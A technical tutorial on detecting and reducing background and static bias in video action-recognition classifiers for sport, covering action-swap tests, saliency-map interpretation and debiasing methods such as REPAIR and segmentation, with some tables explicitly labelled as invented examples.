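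| Model | Options | SHAcc | SBErr |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 400 | 11.7% | 26.2% |
| CLIP | 400 | 4.3% | 15.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 400 | 4.1% | 20.0% |
| Slow-Only | 5 | 35.8% | 55.4% |
| CLIP | 5 | 29.3% | 53.7% |
| SigLIP2 | 5 | 25.5% | 58.9% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 5 | 40.3% | 48.8% |
| InternVL3, 78 billion parameters | 5 | 45.7% | 48.4% |

Every model chose the background's action more often than the person's, though for the largest model the difference was under three points. The format greatly affects the scores. With 400 labels, CLIP had a lower SBErr than Slow-Only (15.1% against 26.2%), but it also recognised far fewer of the people's actions. CLIP gave 3.5 background answers for every person answer, while Slow-Only gave 2.2.

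Making InternVL3 almost ten times larger raised SHAcc by 5.4 points but lowered SBErr by only 0.4. Giving it more frames improved both. This fits the poor results of CLIP and SigLIP2, which received a single frame and so had no movement to use. A sports developer with a fixed budget therefore has reason to try more frames before a larger model, although the evidence comes from one family of models and from everyday actions.

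The averages hide the differences between settings mentioned in the first section. When the background came from an ice-skating clip, CLIP predicted "ice skating" 69% of the time and never predicted the person's action. When it came from a ballet clip, CLIP never predicted "dancing ballet". The SBErr of GPT-4o mini on these videos also varied with the wording of the prompt, from about 42% to 53%, so comparisons between language models should use the same prompt.

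### Separating movement from appearance

An action-swap video transfers the athlete's clothing and equipment along with the body, so a high SHAcc can still come from static bias. To test for this, Li and colleagues built two linked test sets. The first puts moving people on new still backgrounds, which are photographs of places, computer-generated paintings or wavy stripes. The second repeats one frame from each of these videos. A model that relies on movement should do well on the first set and badly on the second. "Contrasted accuracy" is the share of videos that a model gets right when the person moves and wrong when the person is frozen.

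The table gives results on Kinetics for Swin-T, a small video network, and UniFormerV2, a much stronger one initialized with CLIP's pretrained weights. The UniFormerV2 figures come from the *Supplementary Material* by Li, Liu and colleagues.

| Test | Swin-T | UniFormerV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clips | 74.0% | 88.1% |
| New background, person moving | 41.7% | 69.2% |
| New background, person frozen | 18.2% | 44.4% |
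| Contrasted accuracy | 25.9% | 27.1% |

UniFormerV2 scored 27 points higher than Swin-T on new backgrounds, but it also scored 26 points higher when the person did not move. Nearly all of its advantage came from recognizing still images of people. Someone who tested the models only by replacing the background would have concluded that UniFormerV2 understood the action better.

Li and colleagues treat accuracy on frozen people as a sign of bias, which is too strict for sport. One frame of a golfer at the top of the swing shows a club and a distinctive posture. Recognising golf from that posture is sound, but contrasted accuracy penalises a model for it. The measure is most useful for actions that share the same postures, such as dives that differ by half a twist.

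A third set puts the two kinds of evidence in conflict. In one example, a golfer swings on a striped background while a cut-out tennis player stands frozen beside him. When limited to the two actions, Swin-T predicted the moving figure's action for 73% of the Kinetics videos and the frozen figure's for the rest. On HMDB51, with all 51 labels available, adding the frozen figure lowered accuracy from 41.4% to 36.6%. Some of that loss may come from clutter, which could have been tested by adding a frozen figure performing the same action as the moving one. Stadiums contain similar conflicts, since advertising boards often show athletes in mid-action.

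Li and colleagues made two checks that other developers could copy. To confirm that the old scene was gone, they tested a classifier that used only scene features, and it did between 5.6 and 52 times worse on the new backgrounds than on the original clips. They also asked online workers whether the moving part of each video showed the labelled action, and the workers agreed for 96% of UCF101 videos, 86% of HMDB51 videos and 85% of Kinetics videos. The workers had an easier task than the models, because confirming one suggested action is simpler than choosing from 400, but the check shows that most actions were still visible after the original background was removed.

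The tests rank models differently. When Li and colleagues compared eight ways of training Swin-T, the rank correlation between any two of their tests was below 0.75. A good score on one test is therefore not enough to show that a model is free of static bias.

### Real people in the wrong place

Unusual real footage avoids the cut edges and filled gaps left by editing. Weinzaepfel and Rogez's Mimetics dataset contains 713 clips of people miming 50 actions from Kinetics, including tennis, archery and juggling a football. In one clip, footballers celebrate a goal by pretending to bowl with the football, and a video network labelled the clip "shooting goal".

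That network scored 8.6% on Mimetics. A version that used only optical flow scored 11.8%, and a network that used features from a body-pose detector scored 14.2%. On the 584 clips where neither an object nor the scene helped, the three scored 4.5%, 8.0% and 12.7%. On both sets, the networks that could use less of the scene scored higher.

The low scores also have other causes. Mimes exaggerate, and the video network did only half as well on professional mime artists as on other people (4.9% against 9.8%). Kinetics also has many similar labels, such as eating different foods, that are almost impossible to tell apart in mime. When Weinzaepfel and Rogez trained the pose-based network on only the 50 relevant actions, its accuracy rose from 14.2% to 25.1%. The size of the missing object mattered too. The video network beat the pose-based one on actions with a small object or none, such as throwing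 a baseball. In normal footage the hand mostly hides the ball, so the network had learned to use the body. It did much worse on actions with a large object, such as archery.

Mimetics is still useful for checking synthetic tests. Chung and colleagues found that networks with a high SHAcc also tended to do well on Mimetics, so the pasted videos seem to measure something that also matters in real videos. Real clips in rare settings are a milder test than artificial backgrounds. UniFormerV2 scored 81.8% on a set of such clips that Duan and colleagues collected, about six points below its score on ordinary Kinetics clips, while artificial backgrounds lowered its score by 19 points. The two sets contain different clips, and a rare setting may still provide some helpful context, but part of the larger drop probably comes from the artificial look.

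### The right place, but no action

The opposite test keeps the setting and leaves out the action. For *Learning to Deny*, Abdullah, Azad and Rawat (2026) collected real clips that match the classes of UCF101 but lack the defining movement. The class "Not Basketball Dunk", for example, shows players dribbling, passing and shooting on a court. The model chooses from 11 options, including the missing action and the correct answer, "None".

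Most of the models tested recognised more than 90% of the actions that took place. On clips without the action, most answered between 20% and 35% correctly, and the best, VideoLLaMA3, answered 51.5% correctly. Scale helped somewhat, with Qwen2.5-VL scoring 25.1% at 7 billion parameters and 45.7% at 72 billion. Clips that showed only the action's usual people and objects were harder for most models than clips in which people did something else.

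A wrong answer here is not always a sign of background bias, because some language models may avoid "None" when ten concrete answers are available. To tell these causes apart, a developer could show the same models a clip from an unrelated setting with the same options. If they still avoid "None", the answer format is causing the error. If they choose "None" there but answer "dunk" on an empty court, the court is triggering the prediction.

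This test suits sport well because there is plenty of suitable footage. Tennis players, for example, walk back to the baseline, bounce the ball and wait for the umpire in front of the same background as their strokes. To find wrong answers that the background makes plausible, a developer can use Chen and colleagues' method of picking actions that occur in a scene more often than their overall frequency would predict. They measure this with the pointwise mutual information between the action and the scene.

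Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide*, instead keep the background nearly the same and change the event. They generated about 1,000 pairs of videos this way, and current video models had difficulty telling the events apart. A sports archive can supply real pairs, such as a forehand and a backhand from the same camera in the same match.

### Rendered athletes and moving dots

Computer graphics give full control over the scene. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* applied recorded human movements to animated figures and rendered each one in the park, plaza and stadium described earlier. The figure is rendered as part of the scene, so there is no cut edge or gap to fill, and the movement is identical in every version. The full set has 8,400 videos of 20 actions.

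The study also varied the camera's distance. Models did worse on cartwheels, jogging and yoga from one metre away, with only the upper body in view, than from six metres, but they did better on drinking and crying. A developer who changes the background and the camera distance together would not know which had caused a drop in performance.

Some models do not recognise rendered people. Two of the five models performed almost at random even with the most favourable background and camera, so the researchers left them out of later tests. The published comparison of backgrounds also shows only the best score any model reached for each action, so a good result from one model could hide a strong effect on another.

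Point-light clips remove the scene completely, showing only a few moving dots at the main joints of an invisible person. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025) tested models on such clips in *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*. The 158 clips of single people included boxing, jumping jacks and tai chi. With three answers to choose from, two human viewers were right about 93% of the time, while GPT-5 scored 40.5%, Claude Opus 4.1 41.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 29.1%. Guessing on 158 clips would usually give between 26% and 41%, so the models' results are barely distinguishable from chance.

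Kadambi and colleagues gave the models only eight consecutive frames of 128 by 128 pixels from the middle of each recording. At 30 frames per second, that would be about a quarter of a second, which may be too short for a boxer to finish a punch. A low score could reflect the short extract, the unfamiliar dots or a real inability to read body movement. It is not evidence that these models, which date from 2025, ignore the body in ordinary footage.

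### Controls for a sports test

The published action-swap scores come from datasets in which a model has to distinguish tennis from activities such as cooking and playing the violin. They do not measure whether it can tell a forehand from a backhand in a new hall. To test that, a developer has to use footage of the sport itself, and the controls matter more because the differences between labels are smaller.

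A close-fitting mask can reveal the stroke through the hidden player's outline, so covering the player with a fixed-size rectangle is safer, though the rectangle's position still follows the player. Another option is to cover both the player's area and the area occupied by a player in a clip with the other label.

Filling the gap leaves traces too. The new pixels may shimmer along the player's path, and shadows and reflections often remain. To test whether these traces reveal the label, the developer can cut holes in footage of the empty hall, using the masks from real forehands and backhands, and fill them with the same software. If a classifier trained on the resulting videos does better than chance, the filled holes reveal the stroke, and a high score on Background-Only videos is weak evidence that the model uses the background.

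The most useful controls for the action swap change one thing at a time. Suppose the table-tennis club from the first section has a trained model and 200 forehand clips from the north hall, where most forehands were filmed. The developer cuts out each player, racket and ball together and pastes them into different backgrounds, all from cameras in the same position. The figures are invented.

| Version of the north-hall forehand | Labelled "forehand" |
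|---|---|
| Original clip | 94% |
| Pasted back into its own filled background | 90% |
| Pasted into another north-hall forehand clip | 89% |
| Pasted into a south-hall forehand clip | 43% |
| Pasted into a south-hall backhand clip | 40% |

Cutting and filling lowers accuracy by four points, and using another clip from the same hall lowers it by one more. Changing the hall lowers it by 46. The last step, from a forehand background to a backhand background in the same hall, lowers it by only three, so little else in the backhand footage seems to matter. If the developer had made only the last version, they would have seen an SHAcc of 40% and an SBErr of 60%, but they couldn't have told whether the hall, the pasting or something else was responsible.

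Mismatched lighting could also explain the result, because a player lit by the north hall's lamps looks out of place in the south hall. The developer can check this by pasting south-hall players into the north hall. Suppose the model labels 35% of the original south-hall forehands correctly. If mismatched lighting is the problem, accuracy should fall further after the swap. If the model relies on the hall, accuracy should rise, perhaps to 85%, which mismatched lighting is unlikely to cause.

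The test also needs backhands, because a model that answers "backhand" whenever a clip looks odd would produce the same fall in the table. It should use players from many sessions, since one player's dark shirt against a dark wall could otherwise account for much of the result. Someone who knows the sport should also watch a sample of the pasted clips without seeing the labels. If that person can't tell the strokes apart, the model's errors on those clips aren't evidence of background bias.

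## Reading saliency maps of a sports video classifier

A saliency map shows which pixels or frames most influenced a model's prediction, usually as a heat map laid over the clip. An ablation tests a part of the picture that the developer already suspects, and a saliency map can suggest which part to test. If the map highlights the advertising boards behind a player who is serving, the developer has a reason to test the boards.

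### From feature maps to a heat map

The last convolutional layer of an image network outputs a stack of small grids called feature maps. Each grid records how strongly one visual pattern, such as a raised arm or a stretch of blue wall, appears at each position. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that add up each feature map and then compute a label's score as a weighted sum of the totals. If f_k(x,y) is the value of feature map k at position (x,y), and w_k is its weight for label c, the score is

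S_c = Σ_k w_k · Σ_x,y f_k(x,y) = Σ_x,y [ Σ_k w_k · f_k(x,y) ]

The part in square brackets is the class activation map. Its value at each position is that position's contribution to the score. Software enlarges the map to the size of the image and colours it.

Suppose a raised arm adds 2 points to the score for "serve" at one position, while a blue wall adds 0.3 points at each of ten positions, or 3 in total. The arm is the brightest spot on the map, but the wall contributes 60% of the score. Someone who looks only for the brightest spot will miss a cue that is spread over the background.

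Many networks have further layers between the feature maps and the scores, so they have no single weight for each feature map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used gradients instead. A gradient measures how much the score would change if one value in a feature map rose slightly. For video, where the feature maps also have a time position t, the method works as follows:

1. Run the clip through the network and keep the feature maps f_k(t,x,y) and the score S_c.
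2. Compute the gradient of S_c with respect to every value in the feature maps.
3. Average the gradients over all N positions of each feature map to get its weight: α_k = (1/N) · Σ_t,x,y ∂S_c/∂f_k(t,x,y).
4. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative results to zero: L_c(t,x,y) = max(0, Σ_k α_k · f_k(t,x,y)).
5. Enlarge the result to the size and length of the clip.

Step 4 can hide a background cue when there are only two labels. If the north hall lowers the score for "backhand" and leaves the score for "forehand" unchanged, the hall makes the network more likely to predict "forehand", but the forehand map will show nothing on the wall. Grad-CAM works on any quantity that has a gradient, so the developer can map the difference between the two scores. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) that the usual tests of saliency maps neglect questions about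 why the model chose one label over another.

*Saliency Tubes* (Stergiou, Kapidis and colleagues, 2019) extended class activation maps to video in a similar way. In a tai chi clip from UCF101, the heat was strong during a backward step and a left-hand movement, but not during the forward step between them. In a kitchen clip, the heat stayed where a door had been after the door was out of view. Heat on an empty stretch of court may likewise be left over from a player who has just run through it.

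### A few chosen examples

Choi and colleagues used class activation maps to compare an ordinary network with one they had trained to ignore the scene. They overlaid the maps on the middle frame of clips from HMDB51 and UCF101. In their examples, the ordinary network mislabeled the clips and its maps highlighted the surroundings, while the debiased network labeled them correctly and its maps highlighted the person.

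These pictures show that such cases exist and suggest what went wrong in them. They cannot show how common the cases are, because Choi and colleagues chose the clips and did not count the rest. A fair count would include clips that the ordinary network labelled correctly with the heat on the scene, and clips that the debiased network labelled incorrectly with the heat on the person. One frame out of 16 also reveals little about a movement.

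The two maps for a clip may also differ because each explains the label that its own network chose, and only one network chose the right label. Even a single network produces different maps for different labels, so a comparison of two networks should use the same label for both.

### The share of saliency on the athlete

A developer can measure how much saliency falls on the athlete, rather than judge it by eye, by adding up the saliency inside a box around the athlete and dividing it by the total for the clip. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) calls this share "energy pointing". The share means little until the developer compares it with the share of the frame that the box fills.

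Suppose the box around the athlete fills 8% of the frame and contains 20% of the saliency. The ratio is 2.5, meaning the box contains 2.5 times as much saliency as it would if saliency were spread evenly over the frame. Yet 80% of the saliency lies outside the box. Both the ratio and the share belong in the report, since the ratio alone can suggest that the model relies mostly on the athlete, and the share alone that it relies mostly on the background.

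The ratio's maximum also depends on how much of the frame the box covers. It is 12.5 for a box covering 8% of the frame, but only 2 in a close-up where the athlete fills half of it. To compare different shots, the developer can instead divide the average saliency per pixel inside the box by the average outside it. This measure has no such limit and is 2.9 for the example (20/8 divided by 80/92).

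Averages by class and venue are more useful than a single average. The table gives invented figures for the table-tennis club. The box always fills 8% of the frame, and the saliency maps are always computed for the true label.

| Clips | Saliency in the box | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Forehands, north hall | 20% | 2.5 |
| Forehands, south hall | 44% | 5.5 |
| Backhands, north hall | 40% | 5.0 |
| Backhands, south hall | 22% | 2.75 |

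The share is low wherever the hall matches the stroke usually filmed there. A network that uses the hall would produce this pattern, because the north hall supports "forehand" and the south hall does not. If the north hall had busier walls instead, both strokes would have low shares there. The average share over the club's 1,000 clips is 23%, which doesn't show the pattern.

Camera operators keep the athlete near the middle, so a fixed map that always marked the centre would also get a ratio above 1. The developer should calculate that ratio as a baseline. Equipment needs its own box, since class activation maps for photographs of people brushing their teeth or cutting trees highlighted the toothbrush and the chainsaw. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* that the regions people mark as relevant need not be the ones a network uses.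 A map with a low share may therefore accurately describe a biased network, and a high share does not prove that the map is right.

### Small players on a coarse grid

Enlarging a saliency map does not add detail. R(2+1)D-18, a common video network, reduces 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 positions and two time steps. Each position covers eight frames and 2% of the picture.

In a wide shot of football, a player might measure 30 by 80 pixels in a 1,280 by 720 frame and cover about 13% of one grid position. Even if the network used only this player and all the heat fell on that position, about 87% of the heat would appear on the grass. To see how high the share of heat inside the player's box could be, the developer can reduce a mask of the player to the same grid, enlarge it again and measure how much of it still falls inside the box.

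A finer grid helps class activation maps locate objects. In the original work on these maps, Zhou and colleagues compared the standard GoogLeNet image network, which had a 7 by 7 grid, with a version that had a 14 by 14 grid. With the finer grid, the method failed to name and locate the object within five attempts in 43.0% of photographs, down from 49.3%, although it was slightly worse at naming objects. Methods that alter the input and record the effect can work at higher resolution, but they need many runs per clip.

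### Where, but not what

Heat on a player's chest could come from the turn of the shoulders, the colour of the shirt or the number on it. The share of saliency inside the athlete's box can reveal background bias, but it misses static bias from clothing. For example, the share would be high for the network that identified NBA players from their jerseys.

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, try to separate appearance from movement with two maps. The first selects pixels to keep sharp while the rest are blurred. The second selects frames to keep while the rest are replaced with copies of the nearest kept frame, which stops the movement. A program searches for small selections that preserve the prediction.

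On EGTEA Gaze+, a set of kitchen videos filmed from head-mounted cameras, the second map kept an average of only 0.8 of 8 frames for the verb "wash", while the network's confidence stayed at about 90%. Vasu and colleagues treat this as a sign of a possible static shortcut, which still needs testing. A sports developer could look for strokes that show the same pattern.

Separating movement from appearance is less reliable for a typical sports classifier. The kitchen networks predict a verb and a noun separately, which helps assign movement to one map and appearance to the other. Even so, each map responded about as much to the wrong output as to the intended one. For a network with a single label, the method has to use optical flow as a guide. On Something-Something v2, one such network kept its original prediction in only 13% of clips when given only the selected frames.

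### Maps that ignore the network, and maps that disagree

Some saliency methods produce nearly the same map whatever the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image networks with random ones, layer by layer from output to input. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a sharper version of Grad-CAM that incorporates it, hardly changed. Maps from plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM did change, as they should.

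Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new pictures, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of handwritten digits. Its maps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network. On sports footage, such a map would trace the player, racket and net and look convincing.

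*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the pictures and the task. When each picture held several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. Sports frames also contain many objects, so developers should run the test on their own network and footage instead of relying on a published list of good methods. This takes little work. The developer randomises the network's weights, draws the maps again and calculates the correlation between the old and new maps. If the correlation is high, the maps provide little information about the trained network.

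Saliency methods that respond to a model's weights can still disagree. Trędowicz and colleagues applied several of them to VideoMamba, a network that processes the patches of a video in sequence. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, ranked the first of 16 frames as the most important in 86.7% of 300 Kinetics clips. MambaLRP did so in 67.0% and READ, the team's own method, in 28.0%. Chance would give about 6%. The team attributes the preference to the order in which the network processes the frames. MambaLRP still favoured early frames on clips of pure noise, which have no important frame. A developer could easily mistake this preference for evidence that the network recognises an opening shot.

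They also show a tennis clip that the network labelled correctly. READ highlighted the racket and the striking arm and left most of the court unmarked, while Layer-CAM highlighted scattered pieces of background. Only the Layer-CAM map suggests background bias, although both maps explain the same prediction.

To compare the maps' accuracy, the team restored highlighted regions to an empty clip and removed them from a full one. With a good map, the network's confidence rises quickly during restoration and falls quickly during removal. The score is the average confidence during restoration minus the average during removal. On Kinetics, for positions within each frame, MambaLRP scored 0.536, READ 0.433 and Layer-CAM 0.241, compared with 0.053 for a fixed central map and −0.029 for a random one. These averages are a reason to distrust Layer-CAM's map of the tennis clip, but they don't show whether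 that particular map is wrong.

### Deleting the highlighted region

A saliency map becomes evidence of what the classifier uses when deleting the highlighted region changes the prediction more than deleting a random region of the same size. Grad-CAM cannot replace this check because its maps agree only weakly with the effect of covering parts of an image. Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two on 2,510 photographs and found an average rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation for class activation maps was 0.208.

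Tian and Cohen (2026) applied the check to sport in *Explaining Basketball Shot Classifications with Grad-CAM*. They trained R(2+1)D-18 to sort NBA broadcast clips into eight classes of shot, and it scored 69.3% on 1,121 clips from five new games. They quote a 2025 review by Caruso and colleagues that found no dedicated studies of explainability in basketball action recognition.

In the maps of the 20 clips inspected, the heat fell mainly on the shooter, the net or the area below it. In three of the five three-point clips, some heat also fell on the courtside crowd. The crowd may be a background cue, but with only five clips, the true share of three-pointers with this pattern could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The coarse grid could also explain the heat on the crowd, because a shooter near the sideline can share a grid position with the spectators behind.

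Tian and Cohen then blurred a 60-by-60-pixel square at the center of every clip, and accuracy fell to 43.7%. Blurring a randomly placed square of the same size lowered it to 50.9%. They conclude that the model relies on the central region, which usually contains the shooter and net.

The extra loss of 7.2 points is hard to interpret. If the random squares could lie anywhere in the frame, they covered about 61% of the central square on average, so the comparison probably understates the importance of the centre. The centre also contains background. The blur mixed only pixels within a 7 by 7 area, which can erase a ball or a net but leaves the colours of the floor and crowd, so the blur was a poor test of whether the model uses those colours.

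In a second test, Tian and Cohen blurred each clip in steps of 10%, starting with its most salient pixels. Confidence fell much faster than when they blurred pixels in random order. Some of the difference may come from the shape of the blurred area, because salient pixels form solid patches, while random ones are scattered among sharp neighbours that preserve much of the detail. Neither test blurred the crowd separately, so the suspicion raised by the three-point clips remains unresolved.

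A better control moves a mask of the same shape to another part of the background, away from the player and the highlighted region, and repeats this in several places. The choice of fill also matters. Vasu and colleagues prefer blur to a blank patch because it looks more like normal footage, but blur is unsuitable when the suspected cue is a colour. *What Places an Action Boundary?* (2026), a study of models that locate actions in long videos, replaces the deleted steps with features from other videos that do not contain the action, and averages over three such videos. A developer of a sports classifier can do the same with pixels from another hall.

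The following invented results are for north-hall forehands, with the highlighted region taken from the background only.

| Change to the clip | Labelled "forehand" |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| Highlighted region filled from the south hall | 58% |
| Random region filled from the south hall | 89% |
| Highlighted region filled from another north-hall clip | 93% |

Replacing the highlighted region causes a drop of 36 points, compared with 5 for a random region. The last row shows that the editing itself does little harm, so the network must be using something in that region that is specific to the north hall. The developer still has to find out whether it is a poster, a lamp or the colour of the wall.

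Even if deleting the highlighted region had changed nothing, the network might still have relied on another part of the hall, such as the floor. Removing more and more of the background, with a random control at each step, can test for this.

Deletion scores can also mislead. In a study of video attribution, Li and colleagues found that different versions of the score ranked methods differently, and that some versions gave random maps better scores than maps from established methods. They blame the unnatural inputs created by removing pixels, which fool the network. A developer should therefore use at least two kinds of fill for the deleted pixels, and also test the effect of restoring the highlighted region to an otherwise blurred clip.

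When a cue survives these checks, changing the training data tests it further. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell photographs of doctors from photographs of nurses, and it scored 82% on new pictures. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, so the team counted the men and women in the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They then added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, and the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

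## Reducing the cue in the input: crops, body poses and new backgrounds

Adding photographs of female doctors and male nurses helped the network in the last example because it weakened the link between gender and job. In sport, a developer can similarly film the missing combinations of action and venue. If that is impossible, they can change how much each existing clip counts, remove the background or replace it with another.

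### Filming more, or weighting the clips

The table-tennis club has 450 clips of the common stroke and 50 of the rare one in each hall. It could balance the dataset by filming 400 more backhands in the north hall and 400 more forehands in the south, or by discarding clips of the common stroke in each hall until 50 of each stroke are left. It could also keep every clip and give the rare ones more weight in the loss function. The right weight is p(t) · p(z) / p(t,z), the share of clips expected if stroke and hall were unrelated, divided by the actual share. This is 5 for a rare clip and 0.56 for a common one.

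| Option | Clips | Accuracy of the best hall rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the data as they are | 1,000 | 90% |
| Discard common pairings | 200 | 50% |
| Weight the rare pairings | 1,000, worth about 360 | 50% |
| Film 800 clips of the missing pairings | 1,800 | 50% |
| Film 800 clips in a third hall, half of each stroke | 1,800 | 72% |

The figure of 360 is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. It estimates how many equally weighted clips would give an equally precise average.

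Filming is the most expensive option, but it is the only one that adds new information. Filming the missing pairings of label and hall removes the cue, while filming in a third hall only weakens it. However, footage from a third hall also trains the network on another place, so a federation that plans to use the classifier in unfamiliar halls needs both kinds of footage.

Weighting takes almost no extra work and suits a dataset whose records list the venue. However, it relies heavily on the rare clips, and a network may memorise 50 clips of a few players. It also cannot supply missing combinations of action and venue, such as a smash filmed elsewhere when every smash in the dataset comes from one hall.

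### REPAIR

If nobody recorded the venue, the REPAIR method of Li and Vasconcelos can learn the weights from the clips. It gives each clip i a weight w_i between 0 and 1. A fixed network turns the clip into features z_i, and a linear classifier with parameters θ predicts the label y_i from those features. REPAIR then solves

min over w, max over θ: 1 − [ Σ_i w_i · log P(y_i | z_i; θ) ] / [ Σ_i w_i · log p′(y_i) ]

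where p′(y) is the share of the total weight on label y. The whole expression is the 0-to-1 bias measure from the audit, calculated on weighted clips.

Training alternates between two steps. The first adjusts θ to predict the labels better, which raises the expression. The second moves weight towards the clips that the classifier gets wrong, which lowers it. If the features described only the hall, the club's classifier would start by labelling north-hall clips as forehands, and the second step would move weight to the 100 clips that break this rule. If it moved too much weight, the classifier would learn the opposite rule and the weight would move back. This would continue until the hall no longer helped to predict the labels.

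The developer can then train on the weighted clips or select a subset. Li and Vasconcelos tried keeping clips with a weight of at least 0.5, the top half overall, the top half of each class, or each clip with a probability equal to its weight. All four methods reduced the colour bias in their handwritten digits. However, keeping too large a share can leave the cue useful. The top half of the club's clips would contain the 100 rare ones and 400 common ones, so the hall rule would still be right for 80% of them. Keeping the top fifth would reduce this to 50%.

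REPAIR used features from a network trained on photographs to weight the clips in UCF101, HMDB51 and Kinetics. Clips with obvious static cues, such as billiard tables, received low weights. Removing the low-weight clips reduced the measured bias, while removing the same number at random hardly changed it.

Three networks were then trained and tested on REPAIR's selections and on random selections of the same size. On UCF101, a network that handles each frame separately scored 21 points lower on REPAIR's selections than on random ones, averaged over three selection sizes. I3D, which analyses movement, scored only 6.5 points lower. On Kinetics the two drops were much closer, at 14.6 and 12.8 points respectively.

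The result most relevant to a sports developer is from a test on another dataset. Li and Vasconcelos trained I3D on 12 Kinetics actions and tested it on the same actions in HMDB51, which draws largely on films. Mean average precision, the basis of the average-mAP used for football events, rose from 61.5 with all the training clips to 63.5 with a selected 75% of them, and was 63.2 with 25%. The gain is small, and they report no comparison with randomly selected clips for this test. But discarding three-quarters of the training data would normally lower the score, so the selection probably helped.

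They also compared I3D's features for ordinary and reversed clips from Something-Something v2. The average distance between the two sets of features was 2.31 after training on the 25% of HMDB51 clips that REPAIR ranked highest, compared with 2.08 after training on a random 25%. The network trained on REPAIR's selection was therefore more sensitive to the order of events, though this does not show that it used the order correctly.

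REPAIR needs some adaptation for sport. The developer should paint over the athlete before computing the features, as in the audit, because otherwise the method would discard clips in which the posture makes the stroke obvious. Mislabelled clips tend to receive high weights because the classifier gets them wrong, so someone should check the highest-weighted clips for labelling errors. Selecting within each class prevents easy classes from disappearing. REPAIR reweights training and test clips together, so the developer still needs an untouched test set from other venues.

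### Cropping to the athlete

Cropping needs only a person detector. *Revisiting Skeleton-based Action Recognition* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) finds the smallest box that contains every pose in the clip and crops every frame to it. A developer can crop ordinary video the same way. A fixed box preserves the athlete's movement across the frame, such as a run-up or the path of a jump, which a box that follows the athlete would hide.

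Cropping also leaves the player larger in a small input. Shrinking a 720-pixel-high frame to 112 pixels reduces an 80-pixel-tall footballer to about 12 pixels. Cutting out a 160-pixel square around the player and shrinking that to 112 pixels leaves the player 56 pixels tall.

The crop still contains the kit and the floor and wall behind the athlete, and it may exclude the ball, the opponent and the player's position on court. In the grey-box experiment described earlier, hiding everything outside the people in both training and testing lowered accuracy by about nine points. Cropping is a sensible first step when athletes are small in the frame and the action does not depend on distant objects. Because some background remains, the classifier still needs to be tested in new venues.

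### Segmented people and two-branch models

Segmentation also removes the scenery inside the bounding box. Zhou and colleagues used a detector to find the most clearly visible person in each clip, then a segmentation network to follow that person's outline through the frames. They set all other pixels to zero. For sport, the method would also have to keep the racket and ball, and the opponent if the label depends on one.

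The Slow-Only classifier was trained from scratch on eight frames per clip, using 24,668 Kinetics clips of the 50 actions in Mimetics. Training on segmented people reduced SBErr, the share of action-swap videos labelled by the background, from 23.4% to 2.1%. Random guessing among 50 classes would match the background's label 2% of the time, so the segmented model had almost no access to the scene. It recognised people's actions about equally well in swapped and ordinary clips (23.3% and 23.5%), but its accuracy on ordinary clips was less than half that of the model trained on unsegmented video.

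Three other designs keep the scene in the input. The two dual-branch models pass the original and segmented clips through separate early layers, then add or stack the resulting feature maps before the later layers. The weighted-focus model has one branch and a small extra network that outputs a number α between −1 and 1. The model multiplies the features on the person by 1 + α and those on the background by 1 − α. When α is 0.5, for example, the person's features get three times the weight of the background's.

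The team also tested each design with new backgrounds. They cut the person out of every training clip, pasted the cutout onto a random photograph from Places365, and added the new clips to the originals, which doubled the number of training clips. The first figure in each table cell is for training on the original clips alone, and the second is for training on both sets.

| Model | Ordinary clips | SHAcc | SBErr | Mimetics |
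|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-Only | 49.9% / 46.6% | 9.6% / 14.7% | 23.4% / 14.4% | 6.9% / 10.2% |
| Segmented people only | 23.5% / 23.3% | 23.3% / 21.9% | 2.1% / 2.2% | 9.5% / 9.8% |
| Dual-branch, added | 52.2% / 39.7% | 12.8% / 24.3% | 20.4% / 7.7% | 7.9% / 9.1% |
| Dual-branch, stacked | 51.5% / 43.0% | 12.8% / 23.2% | 19.8% / 8.6% | 8.3% / 10.9% |
| Weighted focus | 52.0% / 23.9% | 12.8% / 22.5% | 19.6% / 1.9% | 7.9% / 10.1% |

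On the original clips, the three designs with access to both person and scene gained about two points of ordinary accuracy, but they reduced SBErr by less than four points and still gave about 1.5 background answers for every person answer. A second branch makes the person's outline available, but the loss function does not favor using the outline over the scene when the scene predicts the label just as well.

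Adding new backgrounds had a much larger effect. With them, the stacked model gave nearly three person answers for every background answer, but it scored 8.5 points lower on ordinary clips. The weighted-focus model scored close to the segmented model on all four measures, which suggests that it had learned to suppress the background almost completely.

The pasted training clips resemble the action-swap test, so some of the improvement may come from training on clips with cut edges. The results on Mimetics are better evidence because its clips are real. Every model did better on Mimetics with the added backgrounds, but the dataset has only 713 clips, so Slow-Only's gain of 3.4 points is about 24 clips. The gains from a second branch alone are 7 to 10 clips, too few to show a clear benefit.

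### Pasting athletes into other venues

Zhou and colleagues pasted people onto unrelated photographs, which suits a general classifier better than a sports one. A badminton player pasted into a kitchen loses the court lines and net, and a still photograph removes the camera's movement. Footage from other halls is a better background if the labels depend on the player's position. The developer should match the camera angle and cut out the racket and shuttlecock with the player.

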